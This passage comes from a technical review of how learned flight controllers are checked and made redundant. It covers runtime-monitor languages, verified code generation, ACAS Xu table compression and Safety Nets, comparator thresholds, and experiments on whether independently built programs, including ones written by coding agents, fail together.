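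RTLola, another of these languages, treats each sensor's output as a stream of numbers and calculates new streams from it. Three lines of RTLola can average the altitude over each second and raise an alarm if two successive averages differ by more than five metres. Before flight, the RTLola software can work out how much memory such a monitor needs. It can't do this for every rule. For example, a rule that sets a deadline for each new waypoint needs a separate timer for each one, so its memory use has no limit unless the number of waypoints is limited.

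Schirmer and colleagues also compare a handwritten monitor with one written in RTLola. Both are meant to check that, after a command to climb, three altimeter readings in a row rise within a second. The RTLola version takes six lines, and the handwritten one takes 41 lines of pseudo-code. The handwritten version appears to contain a mistake. It recalculates the condition at every reading but uses only the latest result when the second is up, so it would raise a false alarm if an aircraft climbed at once and then levelled off.

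These languages have drawbacks too. None of them covers every type of rule, engineers have to learn them, and most of the tools come from universities.

### Proving that the generated code matches the rule

A monitor can fail even when its rule is correct, because the code generator may introduce faults. Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier to catch such faults in code generated from Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA uses for experimental drones and rovers. Copilot translates each rule into C, a language common in flight software. CopilotVerifier then tries to prove that each C program raises the same alarms as its rule for every possible sequence of inputs.

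The proof works by induction, like the switching proof for commands. The tool has to show that:

- at the start, the values stored in the C program match those in the rule;
- if the values match before a time step, they match after it, whatever the new inputs are;
- whenever the values match, both versions raise the same alarms and pass on the same data.

An automatic solver handles each part. For a small thermostat monitor that averages five temperatures, it had to prove 5 statements about the start and 44 about a single step. Thirty of the 44 were checks that the program never reads outside its stored array.

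The tool found bugs in Copilot that Copilot's developers have since fixed. In one, the sign function returned 1 for zero in the C code, although the Copilot language defined the result as 0. A monitor that used this function could have behaved differently in flight from the rule its designers had approved.

Scott and colleagues applied the tool to the well-clear rule, and it completed the main proof in less than a second. By default, however, the tool treats each calculation on decimal numbers as an unknown function. The proof therefore shows that the C program performs the same operations as the rule in the same order, but it doesn't show that rounding errors are harmless. The thresholds D and T are inputs, so the verified monitor will apply the wrong limit if someone enters 120 metres instead of 1,200.

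Other verified monitors have flown on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center, where they warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The proof did not cover everything the team needed to show, so they added randomised tests of memory, running time and crashes. The proof also depends on the compiler that turns C into machine instructions. CopilotVerifier checks code compiled without optimisation, so engineers who optimise the flight version have to trust the compiler not to change the monitor's behaviour.

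### The ACAS Xu table

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft. Its horizontal part chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes five tables, one for each possible previous advisory. Each covers 41 distances, 39 bearings to the other aircraft, 39 relative headings, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values of the time until the two lose vertical separation. Each table therefore covers nearly 90 million states and lists the expected cost of every advisory in each state.

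The designers calculated these costs by dynamic programming on a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. In the usual notation, with values in place of costs, the calculation solves

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s, and P is the probability that state s′ comes next. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. A computer applies the equation to every state until the values are consistent with one another. In flight, the system gives the advisory with the highest value.

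Many reinforcement-learning programs estimate the same quantity Q by trial and error, without a formula for P, and they try out only some of the states. Dynamic programming covers every state in the grid without trials, but it is practical only when the engineers can write down P and the grid is small enough to calculate.

The tables take up too much memory, so engineers train neural networks to reproduce them. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), ACAS X needs at least 4 GiB, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB. The trained network is much like a reinforcement-learning policy, since it takes in the state, scores each action and selects the best. But it learned by copying known answers, so engineers can count its mistakes by comparing its output with the table.

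*Reluplex* (2017) reports that neural networks of less than 3 MB could replace the table of more than 2 GB used by ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. Developers had earlier tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing a network at any number of points can't rule out a mistake between them. Reluplex, the solver that gives the paper its title, searches a whole region of inputs for one that breaks a stated property. Each node in these networks outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so once the solver has fixed which nodes are at zero, the network reduces to a linear formula. The networks have six layers of 50 nodes, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and Reluplex saves time by splitting the problem into cases only when it has to. In tests of ten properties on some of the networks, the solver proved some properties, found violations of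 others and sometimes ran out of time. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the network, and the ten properties cover only a small part of what the table specifies.

### How a Safety Net works

A Safety Net doesn't require the network to be right everywhere. It stores the table's answer for every region where the network might be wrong. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* introduced the design in 2021 for ACAS Xu's horizontal advice:

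1. Engineers train the network on the whole table. Overfitting, normally a fault, does no harm here because the aim is to memorise the table.
2. They divide the inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring table entries.
3. For each box, a verification program works out which advisories the network could give anywhere inside it and compares them with the table's.
4. If the program can't confirm that they agree, the engineers put the box and its table entries into a store.
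5. In flight, a check module looks in the store first. If the current state falls in a stored box, the system uses the table's advice. Otherwise it runs the network.

A box goes into the store even if the network is right but the program fails to prove it. Failing to prove such cases therefore increases memory use but does not affect correctness.

Christensen and colleagues summarise the results of that study, which covered 304,000 boxes. All had no time left until the loss of vertical separation and the same fixed pair of speeds. DeepPoly, a fast program, checked the boxes first, and Reluplex and a similar solver worked on those it couldn't decide. The two best networks had 95.4% and 95.8% agreement with the table. The networks took up at least 122 MB, and the stores less than 0.2 MB.

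In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published the first Safety Nets that others can download and reproduce. They used two simplified open-source systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. They checked every grid point instead of boxes and stored each point where a network's output was wrong.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
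| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share of points the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

These shares leave about 7,500 stored points for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. On an ordinary processor, each answer took 20 to 46 microseconds on average, and the system needs only one per second.

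Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB of ACAS X, which makes the saving look larger than it is, because HCAS and VCAS are far smaller problems. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte for each advisory would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net. The VCAS list would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of its Safety Net. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would shrink the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB. Because HCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, it has far fewer states than the full ACAS Xu, which they say would have around 1.2 billion for each network. A network might save more memory at that scale, but no one has yet built a Safety Net that large.

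### Grid points and whole regions

The DLR study established agreement only at grid points, which is a weaker result than the 2021 study's proof over whole boxes. An aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point, and a network can give the right advice at all eight corners of a three-dimensional box but the wrong advice in the middle.

The DLR design avoids this problem by rounding each state to the nearest grid point before using the store or the network. The engineers have therefore checked every answer, but an answer may be for a slightly different encounter. If the 41 bearings in HCAS are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. For an intruder 20,000 feet away, this shifts the position sideways by nearly 1,600 feet.

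The effect of rounding depends on what the original system does between grid points, which the two 2026 papers describe differently. Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate between neighbouring entries, so rounding can produce different advice. Boniol and colleagues say ACAS Xu uses the nearest entry, in which case rounding on the same grid doesn't change the advice.

The box method is also looser in that, if the table advises left at one corner of a box and right at another, the network can give either advice anywhere in the box and still pass. That may be harmless, since two opposite turns can both be safe, but the method doesn't test whether they are.

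### Agreement with the table and safety in the air

A high overall rate of agreement can hide errors in the states where they do the most harm. Boniol and colleagues tested five of the widely used ACAS Xu networks against the tables. The networks agreed with the tables on 92% to 99% of states where the advice was "clear of conflict", but on only 57% to 70% of states where it was to turn. If nine states in ten need no action, a network that is right on 98% of those and 60% of the rest still scores 94% overall. A Safety Net would correct the errors in turn advice, but it would have to store a large share of the states in which the aircraft needs to manoeuvre.

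A network that agrees perfectly with its table is only as good as the table. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on the tables, and four failed on at least one table. A network that copied the tables perfectly would also violate those four, including some that Reluplex had proved on the networks it checked. The comparison may not be exact, because the original properties concern the scores of the advisories and their method keeps only the winning advisory. However, they confirmed each violation in the original tables, and they leave open whether the tables or the properties are wrong.

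Their method also weakens the case for using a network. They converted each table into a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes-or-no questions that merges identical branches. The diagram gives the same advice as the table at every grid point and takes up 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table instead of 944 MB. Much of the saving comes from discarding the scores, which ACAS Xu needs to handle several intruders at once, so the diagrams work for only one intruder. The DLR networks have the same limitation because they also learned only the winning advisory.

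The table itself may be unsafe, because dynamic programming finds the best advice for the probabilities in the model, and a real intruder may turn in a way that the model treats as very unlikely. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses verification of the tables using hybrid games, which model opposing choices in a continuously moving system. Other researchers have analysed whole encounters, in which the aircraft follows the advice, the geometry changes and the system advises again. Christensen and colleagues cite proofs of this kind for the HCAS and VCAS networks, and a later comparison in which no tool was both complete and able to handle large problems.

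Most deep reinforcement-learning policies have no table to check them against. The interceptor drone's policy takes 114 numbers as input, 38 from each of three moments. Even if each number could take only ten values, a table would need 10¹¹⁴ entries, whereas the five ACAS Xu tables cover about 450 million states. Engineers who had the right answer for every state would also have little reason to train a policy by trial and error.

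They could still check boxes, but against a safety property instead of the table. For a policy with few inputs, a verification program could try to prove a property such as "never turn towards an intruder less than 5,000 feet away" for each box. The monitor would then hand control to the backup in every box where the proof failed. This would guarantee the property, but an aircraft can obey it throughout an encounter and still collide.

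## What disagreement between redundant controllers reveals in theory

An engineer without a reference table or a full definition of safe flight can still run a second controller on the same task and compare the outputs. The comparison is simple arithmetic, but the result is harder to interpret because controllers can disagree when both are healthy or agree when both are faulty.

### From two outputs to an alarm

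In every control cycle, a comparator:

1. matches outputs that the controllers computed for the same moment;
2. subtracts one from the other;
3. tests whether the size of the difference exceeds a threshold;
4. counts how many readings in a row have exceeded it;
5. raises an alarm, votes a controller out or calls the backup controller once the count reaches a set number.

The outputs need to be matched in time because each computer may run on its own clock. If the elevator command is changing by 20 degrees a second and one output is 50 milliseconds older than the other, they will differ by 1 degree even if nothing is wrong. *An Analysis of Redundancy Management Algorithms for Asynchronous Fault Tolerant Control Systems* (Davis, 1987) tested five designs for a NASA helicopter system with four unsynchronised computers. Four of the five used each signal's recent slope to estimate its value at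 a common time. This worked well on smooth signals but badly on noisy ones, because noise corrupts the slope.

The remaining design skipped the slope estimate and used lenient limits. Every 50 milliseconds, it checked whether each computer's average difference from the others exceeded 4% of the signal's amplitude. It rejected a computer after 20 readings (one second) over that limit and readmitted it after 40 consecutive readings within it.

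In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) distinguish checking that outputs agree within a threshold from checking that every bit matches. Identical programs running in step on the same inputs should match exactly, so any difference points to a fault. The computers must first agree on those inputs, because a tiny difference in the airspeed each one reads would break the match. Controllers of different design never match exactly, so they always need a threshold.

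### Finding the failed controller

When only two controllers are running and they disagree, the system can warn the pilot or call the backup controller, but it can't safely pick one of them. With a third, it can select the middle value. For outputs of 2.1, 2.3 and 15 degrees, the middle value is 2.3, while the average is about 6.5, which no healthy controller proposed. If only one controller fails, the middle value always lies within the range of the two healthy outputs, so the aircraft stays under reasonable control while the comparator is still counting readings. Yeh's (2007) patent application, *Methods and apparatus for implementing mid-value selection functions*, describes this selection for the commands of a fly-by-wire system with several flight computers.

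However, if two of the three controllers fail in the same direction, the middle value is faulty. Once the system has voted one controller out, only two remain. The five designs that Davis tested all stopped after detecting two failures among the four computers, because they had no reliable way to tell which of the remaining two was drifting.

Steady differences were harder to detect than sudden ones. With 1% noise, the lenient design detected 74% of slow drifts, while the others detected at least 95%. None of the five designs reliably detected a constant offset, or could identify the correct pair when two of the four computers had one. The tests used artificial signals in runs of at most ten seconds, so the percentages are weak evidence about real flights. Constant offsets still matter for learned controllers, because two separately trained policies may hold slightly different speeds or bank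 angles for a whole flight without either being wrong.

### Noise, thresholds and persistence

Suppose the difference between two healthy controllers is Gaussian noise with a mean of zero. A comparator that checks them 50 times a second, with a threshold of four standard deviations, will raise about 11 false alarms an hour, because it makes 180,000 comparisons in that time and each has a 0.000063 probability of exceeding the threshold.

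Alves and colleagues suggest allowing a whole-aircraft monitor one false alarm a year, or roughly one in 10,000 hours. Eleven false alarms an hour is more than 100,000 times that rate. Raising the threshold to six standard deviations would cut the rate to about one in 2,800 hours, but the comparator would then miss larger failures.

A persistence rule, which requires several readings in a row above the threshold, is much more effective if each reading's noise is independent of the last. But gusts and sensor filters produce noise that carries over from one reading to the next. The right-hand column below is for noise that changes only every 0.2 seconds, or every ten readings.

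| Readings in a row needed | False alarms, independent noise | False alarms, noise lasting 0.2 s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 an hour | 1.1 an hour |
| 2 | 1 in 1,400 hours | 1.1 an hour |
| 3 | 1 in 22 million hours | 1.1 an hour |
| 11 | practically none | 1 in 14,000 hours |

Persistent noise trips the threshold less often, but each trip lasts ten readings, so waiting for three readings removes none of them. Waiting helps only if the wait is longer than the noise.

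A steady offset between healthy controllers also causes many more false alarms. If they differ by one standard deviation on average, a four-standard-deviation threshold trips about 240 times an hour instead of 11. Engineers therefore have to measure how healthy controllers differ in flight before they choose the monitor's settings.

Requiring a disagreement to persist before raising the alarm also gives a real failure more time to affect the aircraft. An aircraft rolling at 30 degrees a second banks by 30 degrees during a one-second wait. A rapidly oscillating fault may never trigger the alarm, because the count resets each time the disagreement falls back within the threshold. To catch such faults, engineers can use a counter that rises with each bad reading and falls only slowly with good ones.

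### What each kind of redundancy can catch

| Second controller | Failures that can separate the outputs | Failures that both are likely to share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy on a separate computer | Hardware faults, such as corrupted memory | Errors of design or training |
| Same training, different random seed | Errors that depend on chance during training | Errors in the reward or simulator |
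| Different algorithm or simulator | Errors peculiar to one algorithm or simulator | Wrong requirements, gaps in both simulators |
| Conventional controller | Most errors of learning | Wrong requirements, bad data from shared sensors |

Redundant copies of ordinary software can sometimes tolerate a shared design fault, because many such faults appear only in particular internal states. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) cites records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step and tolerated 82% of the failures caused by software. A frozen policy that responds only to its present observation has no such internal state, so its copies could disagree only if their sensor readings differed.

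A random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices in training, including the network's initial weights. Different seeds produce different networks, and the size of the difference depends on the task. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared ten training runs on each of 18 simulated control tasks. The runs ended with different estimates of future reward, and the spread of these estimates varied from task to task. Early disagreement between two estimating networks within a single run accounted for 77% of that variation. Engineers might be able to use this early disagreement to predict where retraining will produce variety, but not whether the resulting policies will fail in different situations.

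If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, engineers can also sample one frozen network twice and compare the results. *RESETTLE* (2026) uses the difference between the two samples to decide when a robot needs correction, and treats it as a proxy for uncertainty rather than a test of failure. Both samples come from the same trained weights, so they can agree on a wrong action.

Training the policies in different simulators makes them differ further. If only one of two simulators models flight beyond the stall, the policies may disagree as a stall approaches. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, note that replicated computing leaves learned components open to correlated design faults, and see this as a reason to use different algorithms or sensors. Littlewood and colleagues caution that using different sensors reduces the chance of a shared physical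 failure but is no evidence that the processing behind them has different design errors.

A conventional controller shares neither the learned controller's reward nor its training, so it differs from it the most. But the two will also disagree where the learned controller is better, for example on a damaged aircraft that the conventional controller's gains don't suit. A disagreement threshold wide enough to allow for that could hide a real error. Where engineers have verified the conventional controller, they can settle a disagreement in its favour without a third vote, which makes the arrangement a form of Simplex.

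### Why separately built controllers fail together

Suppose two controllers each fail on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on one flight in 100 million. If 5% of each controller's failures are shared with the other, both fail on about one flight in 200,000, or 500 times as often.

The shared failures account for almost all of this. If p is each controller's failure rate and β the shared fraction, the chance that both fail is

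βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each controller fails with probability p = 0.0001 and shares 5% of its failures with the other (β = 0.05), a shared failure is more than 500 times as likely as two independent failures at once. Making each controller ten times more reliable with the same β makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, whereas it would make a fully independent pair a hundred times more reliable. To come within a factor of two of the one in 100 million failure probability that independence would give, engineers would have to show that the controllers share no more than about one failure in 10,000.

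Some common-cause failures have an obvious source, such as ice on a shared airspeed sensor. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, modelled how programs fail together even without one. Let θ(x) be the chance that a program picked at random from all those developers might write fails in situation x. For a policy, θ(x) would be the share of all possible training runs that produce a policy that fails in x. In any one situation, two independently built controllers both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over the situations the aircraft meets,

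P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average and Var the variance. The term (E[θ])² is the probability that both controllers fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if every situation is equally difficult, and otherwise it adds to the risk that both fail. When one controller fails, the situation is probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail too.

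Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with five situations and four possible programs. A program picked at random fails with probability 0.0058. Two programs picked this way both fail with probability 0.0037, compared with 0.0000336 if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

The model also gives one way the 5% in the flight example could arise. Suppose every failure happens on the one flight in 500 that meets severe weather, and 5% of policies fail on such a flight. Each policy then fails on one flight in 10,000 overall, and both fail on 1/500 × 0.05², or one in 200,000. If failures instead happen only on one flight in 5,000, where half of all policies fail, each policy is as reliable as before, but both fail on one flight in 20,000.

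Software engineers can rarely measure θ, because they would need many independently written versions of the same program. Reinforcement learning makes this easier in principle, because engineers could train hundreds of policies from different seeds and run them all through the same simulated encounter to estimate θ. The estimate would cover only what the simulator models, so it would leave out the situations in which every policy fails because they lack relevant training.

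Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), extended the model to controllers built by deliberately different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations and negative if each tends to succeed where the other fails. If A's policies fail only in icing and B's only in strong crosswinds, they never fail together on a flight that meets just one of these conditions, so the pair can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance for a real system. They expected policies from different methods to share some failures, but fewer than policies from the same method.

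Difference alone is a poor reason to choose a second controller. In the flight example, two controllers built by the same method fail together on one flight in 200,000. Replacing the second with one that fails on one flight in ten would raise that rate to one in 100,000, even if its failures were completely independent of the first controller's.

Diversity can make majority voting worse. Suppose three hard situations each arise on one flight in 20,000. Three copies of a controller that fails in two of these situations would fail together on two flights in 20,000. Three different controllers, each failing in a different pair of the situations, would be just as reliable individually, but two of the three would fail in every hard situation. If the two wrong outputs win the vote, the system fails on three flights in 20,000, 50% more often than with the copies.

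These formulas describe averages over all the controllers that a method might produce. A particular pair may share many more failures than average or hardly any, so engineers still have to test the two policies that will fly.

### Opposite turns that are both safe

The failure models assume that an output is either right or wrong, but in many avoidance problems several outputs are right. Suppose an intruder is 3,000 metres dead ahead and closing at 150 m/s. One policy commands a 30-degree left bank and the other a 30-degree right bank. Either turn may avoid the intruder, but averaging the two commands gives wings level, which leads to a collision in 20 seconds.

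Selecting the middle value doesn't solve the problem, because if a third controller has failed and commands wings level, its output lies between the two safe turns and is selected. Averaging and mid-value selection both depend on every command between two safe commands also being safe. This holds for small elevator corrections but not for a choice between turning left and right. A majority vote between "left" and "right" avoids the unsafe middle, but the system must then hold its choice, because alternating between the two turns also keeps the aircraft close to its original path.

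Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Making two action heads agree*, studied disagreement in robot arms that had learned from demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning. Their policy produced each movement twice, as joint angles and as positions of the hand, and a comparator measured the gap between them. This gap was the best failure signal they tested, but it could also cause false alarms when the two versions took different valid routes around an obstacle. On one benchmark, these harmless differences added 1.57 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. An aircraft's false-alarm rate would depend on how often it meets encounters with two good escape routes.

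The study also has a way to tell informative agreement from empty agreement. Consider only encounters in which both controllers make a valid choice. If one turns left in a share q of them and the other in a share p, unrelated choices would differ at a rate of

q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

If two controllers each turn left in half of encounters, chance alone makes them disagree 50% of the time, so an observed disagreement rate of 10% means their choices are related. If both turn left 90% of the time, the chance rate is 18%, and an observed rate of 18% is no sign of a relation. If both always turn left, the observed and chance rates are both zero, so their perfect agreement is no sign that either controller is responding to the encounter.

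One remedy is to give both controllers a shared signal so that they choose the same side. Sun and colleagues achieved almost complete coordination this way in purpose-built tests, but on the benchmark the signal did not reduce false alarms by the target amount. The two outputs had seldom chosen different routes on the benchmark, so there was little to coordinate. In an aircraft, a shared signal would also add a new source of common-cause failure, since one wrong signal could send both controllers the wrong way.

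### Comparing outcomes instead of commands

A comparator can instead predict the outcome of each command and compare those outcomes. In the head-on encounter, the bank commands differ by 60 degrees, but the predicted miss distances may both be about 1,000 metres, in which case the comparator would treat the two turns as equally good.

Comparing outcomes can also reveal small differences that matter. A difference of 0.5 m/s² in vertical acceleration might fall below a command threshold, but if it lasts 10 seconds, it separates the two flight paths by 25 metres. A difference of 5 m/s² for a single 20-millisecond step changes the vertical speed by only 0.1 m/s, which separates the paths by about 1 metre over 10 seconds.

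Comparing predicted outcomes requires a model of the aircraft and the intruder. If one model predicts both outcomes, any error in it affects both sides of the comparison. An engineer must also specify which differences in outcome matter, and one who can do so has most of what an envelope check needs. Bansal and colleagues, whose system is for cars, test whether a proposed action belongs to a set of safe actions instead of matching commands, so opposite turns can both pass.

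Alves and colleagues reach a similar position for aircraft. They recommend monitoring the state of the whole aircraft against models of safe flight instead of second-guessing the learned function. Their bound on the risk is

c₁ × F × P₁ + c₂ × P₂

F is the chance that the aircraft, including its pilot and automation, gets into an unsafe condition, P₁ is the chance that the monitor misses it, and P₂ is the chance of a false alarm. The costs of the two errors are c₁ and c₂. Multiplying F by P₁ is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller fails, so the monitor is required to have a different design and be physically separate from the rest of the system. The Eckhardt–Lee result gives reason to doubt that different design and physical separation alone make the failures independent, because the same unusual situation may be difficult for both the monitor and the controller.

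Command checks are still faster, because an abnormal command appears before the aircraft responds to it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that combining checks for inconsistent actions with checks on task progress caught failures earlier and more reliably than either kind alone. The work concerned robots handling objects, but the same combination would suit a flight controller too.

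### What engineers can infer from an alarm or from silence

A disagreement means only that the outputs differ by more than the threshold. The chance that it comes from a failure depends on how often healthy controllers disagree. With the 5% shared fraction, exactly one controller fails on about 1.9 flights in 10,000. If harmless disagreements trip the comparator on one flight in 100, only about one alarm in 54 comes from a failure. If a better comparison reduces harmless disagreements to one flight in 10,000, about two-thirds of alarms come from failures.

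Switching to the backup controller when the two disagree can still be sensible if the backup is safe and the interruption does little harm. But the disagreement doesn't justify concluding that the learned controller is at fault unless there is a third source to compare against or a verified reason to trust the other controller.

How much agreement reduces the risk depends on the shared fraction. At a shared fraction of 5%, agreement lowers the chance that the output is wrong from one in 10,000 to one in 200,000, if every failure of a single controller pushes the difference past the threshold. In the five-situation example, it lowers the chance only from 0.58% to 0.37%. These figures slightly overstate the risk from shared failures, because two controllers that fail in different directions will trip the comparator, but they understate the risk from dangerous errors that stay under the threshold.

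The comparator doesn't record failures in which both controllers make the same mistake, so even thousands of flights without a disagreement can't establish what fraction of failures the controllers share. To count shared failures, engineers need a separate standard of correct behaviour, such as the reference program that Knight and Leveson used in their experiment on independently written software.

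## Experiments on whether independently built controllers fail together

Researchers have counted shared failures in ordinary software since the 1980s. There is much less evidence about learned flight controllers, and most of it comes from other kinds of robots or from policies trained by imitation.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it with one another. The program was part of a simplified missile-defence system. It read a set of radar points, tested 15 geometric conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produced 241 results.

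Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers used a different 200 for each program, so that screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed a case if any of its 241 results differed. Knight and Leveson estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about 20 years to arise in service.

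Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. The least reliable program failed 9,656 tests.

To test for independence, the researchers took each program's own failure rate, pᵢ, and calculated the chance that two or more would fail on the same test:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fail) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given test is the product of all the (1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability that program i fails. Knight and Leveson don't print the predicted number of tests on which at least two programs fail, but the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) puts it at 127 of the million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times the prediction and some 100 standard deviations above it. On two of the tests, eight programs failed together.

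A comparator usually has two controllers, and the published tables allow the same calculation for pairs of the 27 programs. The average program failed on 702 tests, and the average pair failed together on 13, compared with 0.36 if failures were independent. So when one program failed, another picked at random had a 1.8% chance of failing too, compared with 0.05% under independence. That is below the 5% shared fraction used in the earlier flight example, but still about 36 times the independent rate.

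Pairs of programs varied widely around the average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and one from Irvine failed on all of the same tests. Many other pairs never failed together.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one condition, the program had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line from the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program but only 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

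Knight and Leveson rejected, with 99% confidence, the hypothesis that the programs failed independently on this problem. They concluded that redundant software may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest, but not that it is useless. They advised against using it where a failure could kill people until more evidence was available.

### The objections and the reply

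Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of redundant software, criticised Knight and Leveson's experiment for years, as did several of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics called the programs a casual classroom product and said 200 acceptance tests were too few for software that lives depend on. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 tests only screened programs for the experiment. The programs' average failure rate was also lower than any the UCLA group had published, although Knight and Leveson conceded that one UCLA experiment may have used deliberately hard cases. They agreed that professionals might have produced different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer shared failures. The program written by the one Irvine participant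 with more than ten years of professional experience shared failures with the program of a Virginia student who had none.

The critics also cited a UCLA study in which six teams wrote flight-control software in six languages. The study found only one identical pair among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, as had often happened in their own experiment. The UCLA papers reported no test of whether failures coincided. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

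Another objection, more important for a comparator, was that two programs that fail on the same test may give different wrong answers. The critics argued that this shouldn't count as a system failure, because no wrong answer wins the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. That is true of three controllers that must keep an aircraft flying by majority vote. But if a trusted backup controller is available, two different wrong commands still trip the comparator and the backup takes over. In that arrangement, exact comparison would have missed at most 13 shared failures in a million.

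The best answer to the critics was a repetition of the experiment led by NASA, in which a team from four universities produced 20 programs from one specification, using a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 cases. One of the critics took part. According to Knight and Leveson, that study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently.

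Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show that software versions fail independently, for the same reasons it can't directly demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. They don't think the informal arguments for independence are strong enough to replace the missing data.

### The same task given to AI coding agents

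In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Coding agents are AI systems that write and test software from written instructions. They tried 69 combinations of agent, language model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

The table gives average failures per million tests for single programs and for groups of three that decide by majority vote.

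| Experiment | Programs | Single program | Three with a vote | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | about 18 times |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | about 30 times |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | about 3 times |

Voting reduced failures in all three experiments, but by much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. If Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently, voting would have reduced their failures by a factor of more than 600.

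Two or more of the agents' programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Most of the shared failures had one cause. Two of the 15 conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger. Changing the programming language or the agent didn't prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs written in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same tests.

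Voting lowered the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but most of that improvement comes from outvoting one bad program, which a longer acceptance test would probably have caught. That program accounts for 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and the other 47 average about 173 each. The lower average is therefore weaker support for redundancy than Ron and colleagues suggest. They report that 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed, but at least 10,296 of those contain two or more programs that never failed on their own.

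### Separately trained drone policies

No one appears to have published a controlled experiment that counts the shared failures of independently trained reinforcement-learning flight controllers flown through the same encounters. The nearest evidence from aircraft is a simulated drone trial in *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a preprint by a single author at a company. Its policies learned by imitating an expert planner, so the results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

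Lee trained six versions of a policy to fly a quadrotor through simulated forests and tested each on the same 180 missions. The versions differed in how much training data they received, which inputs they used and how the training weighted the examples. Without a separate safety system, the best version completed only 38 missions and the worst completed 20.

When policies fail this often, any two will fail on mostly the same missions by chance, so the successes are more informative. The best policy completed 38 missions and another completed 28. If their results were independent, they would be expected to share about 6 successes, but they shared 12. Over the nine pairs for which Lee gives figures, the shared successes add up to 75, compared with about 39 expected if the results were independent.

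Some missions were easier than others, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. But accounting for tree density raises the expected overlap for the first pair only from 6 to about 8, which explains less than a third of the excess overlap. The rest may come from difficult spots within a forest or from behaviors the policies shared.

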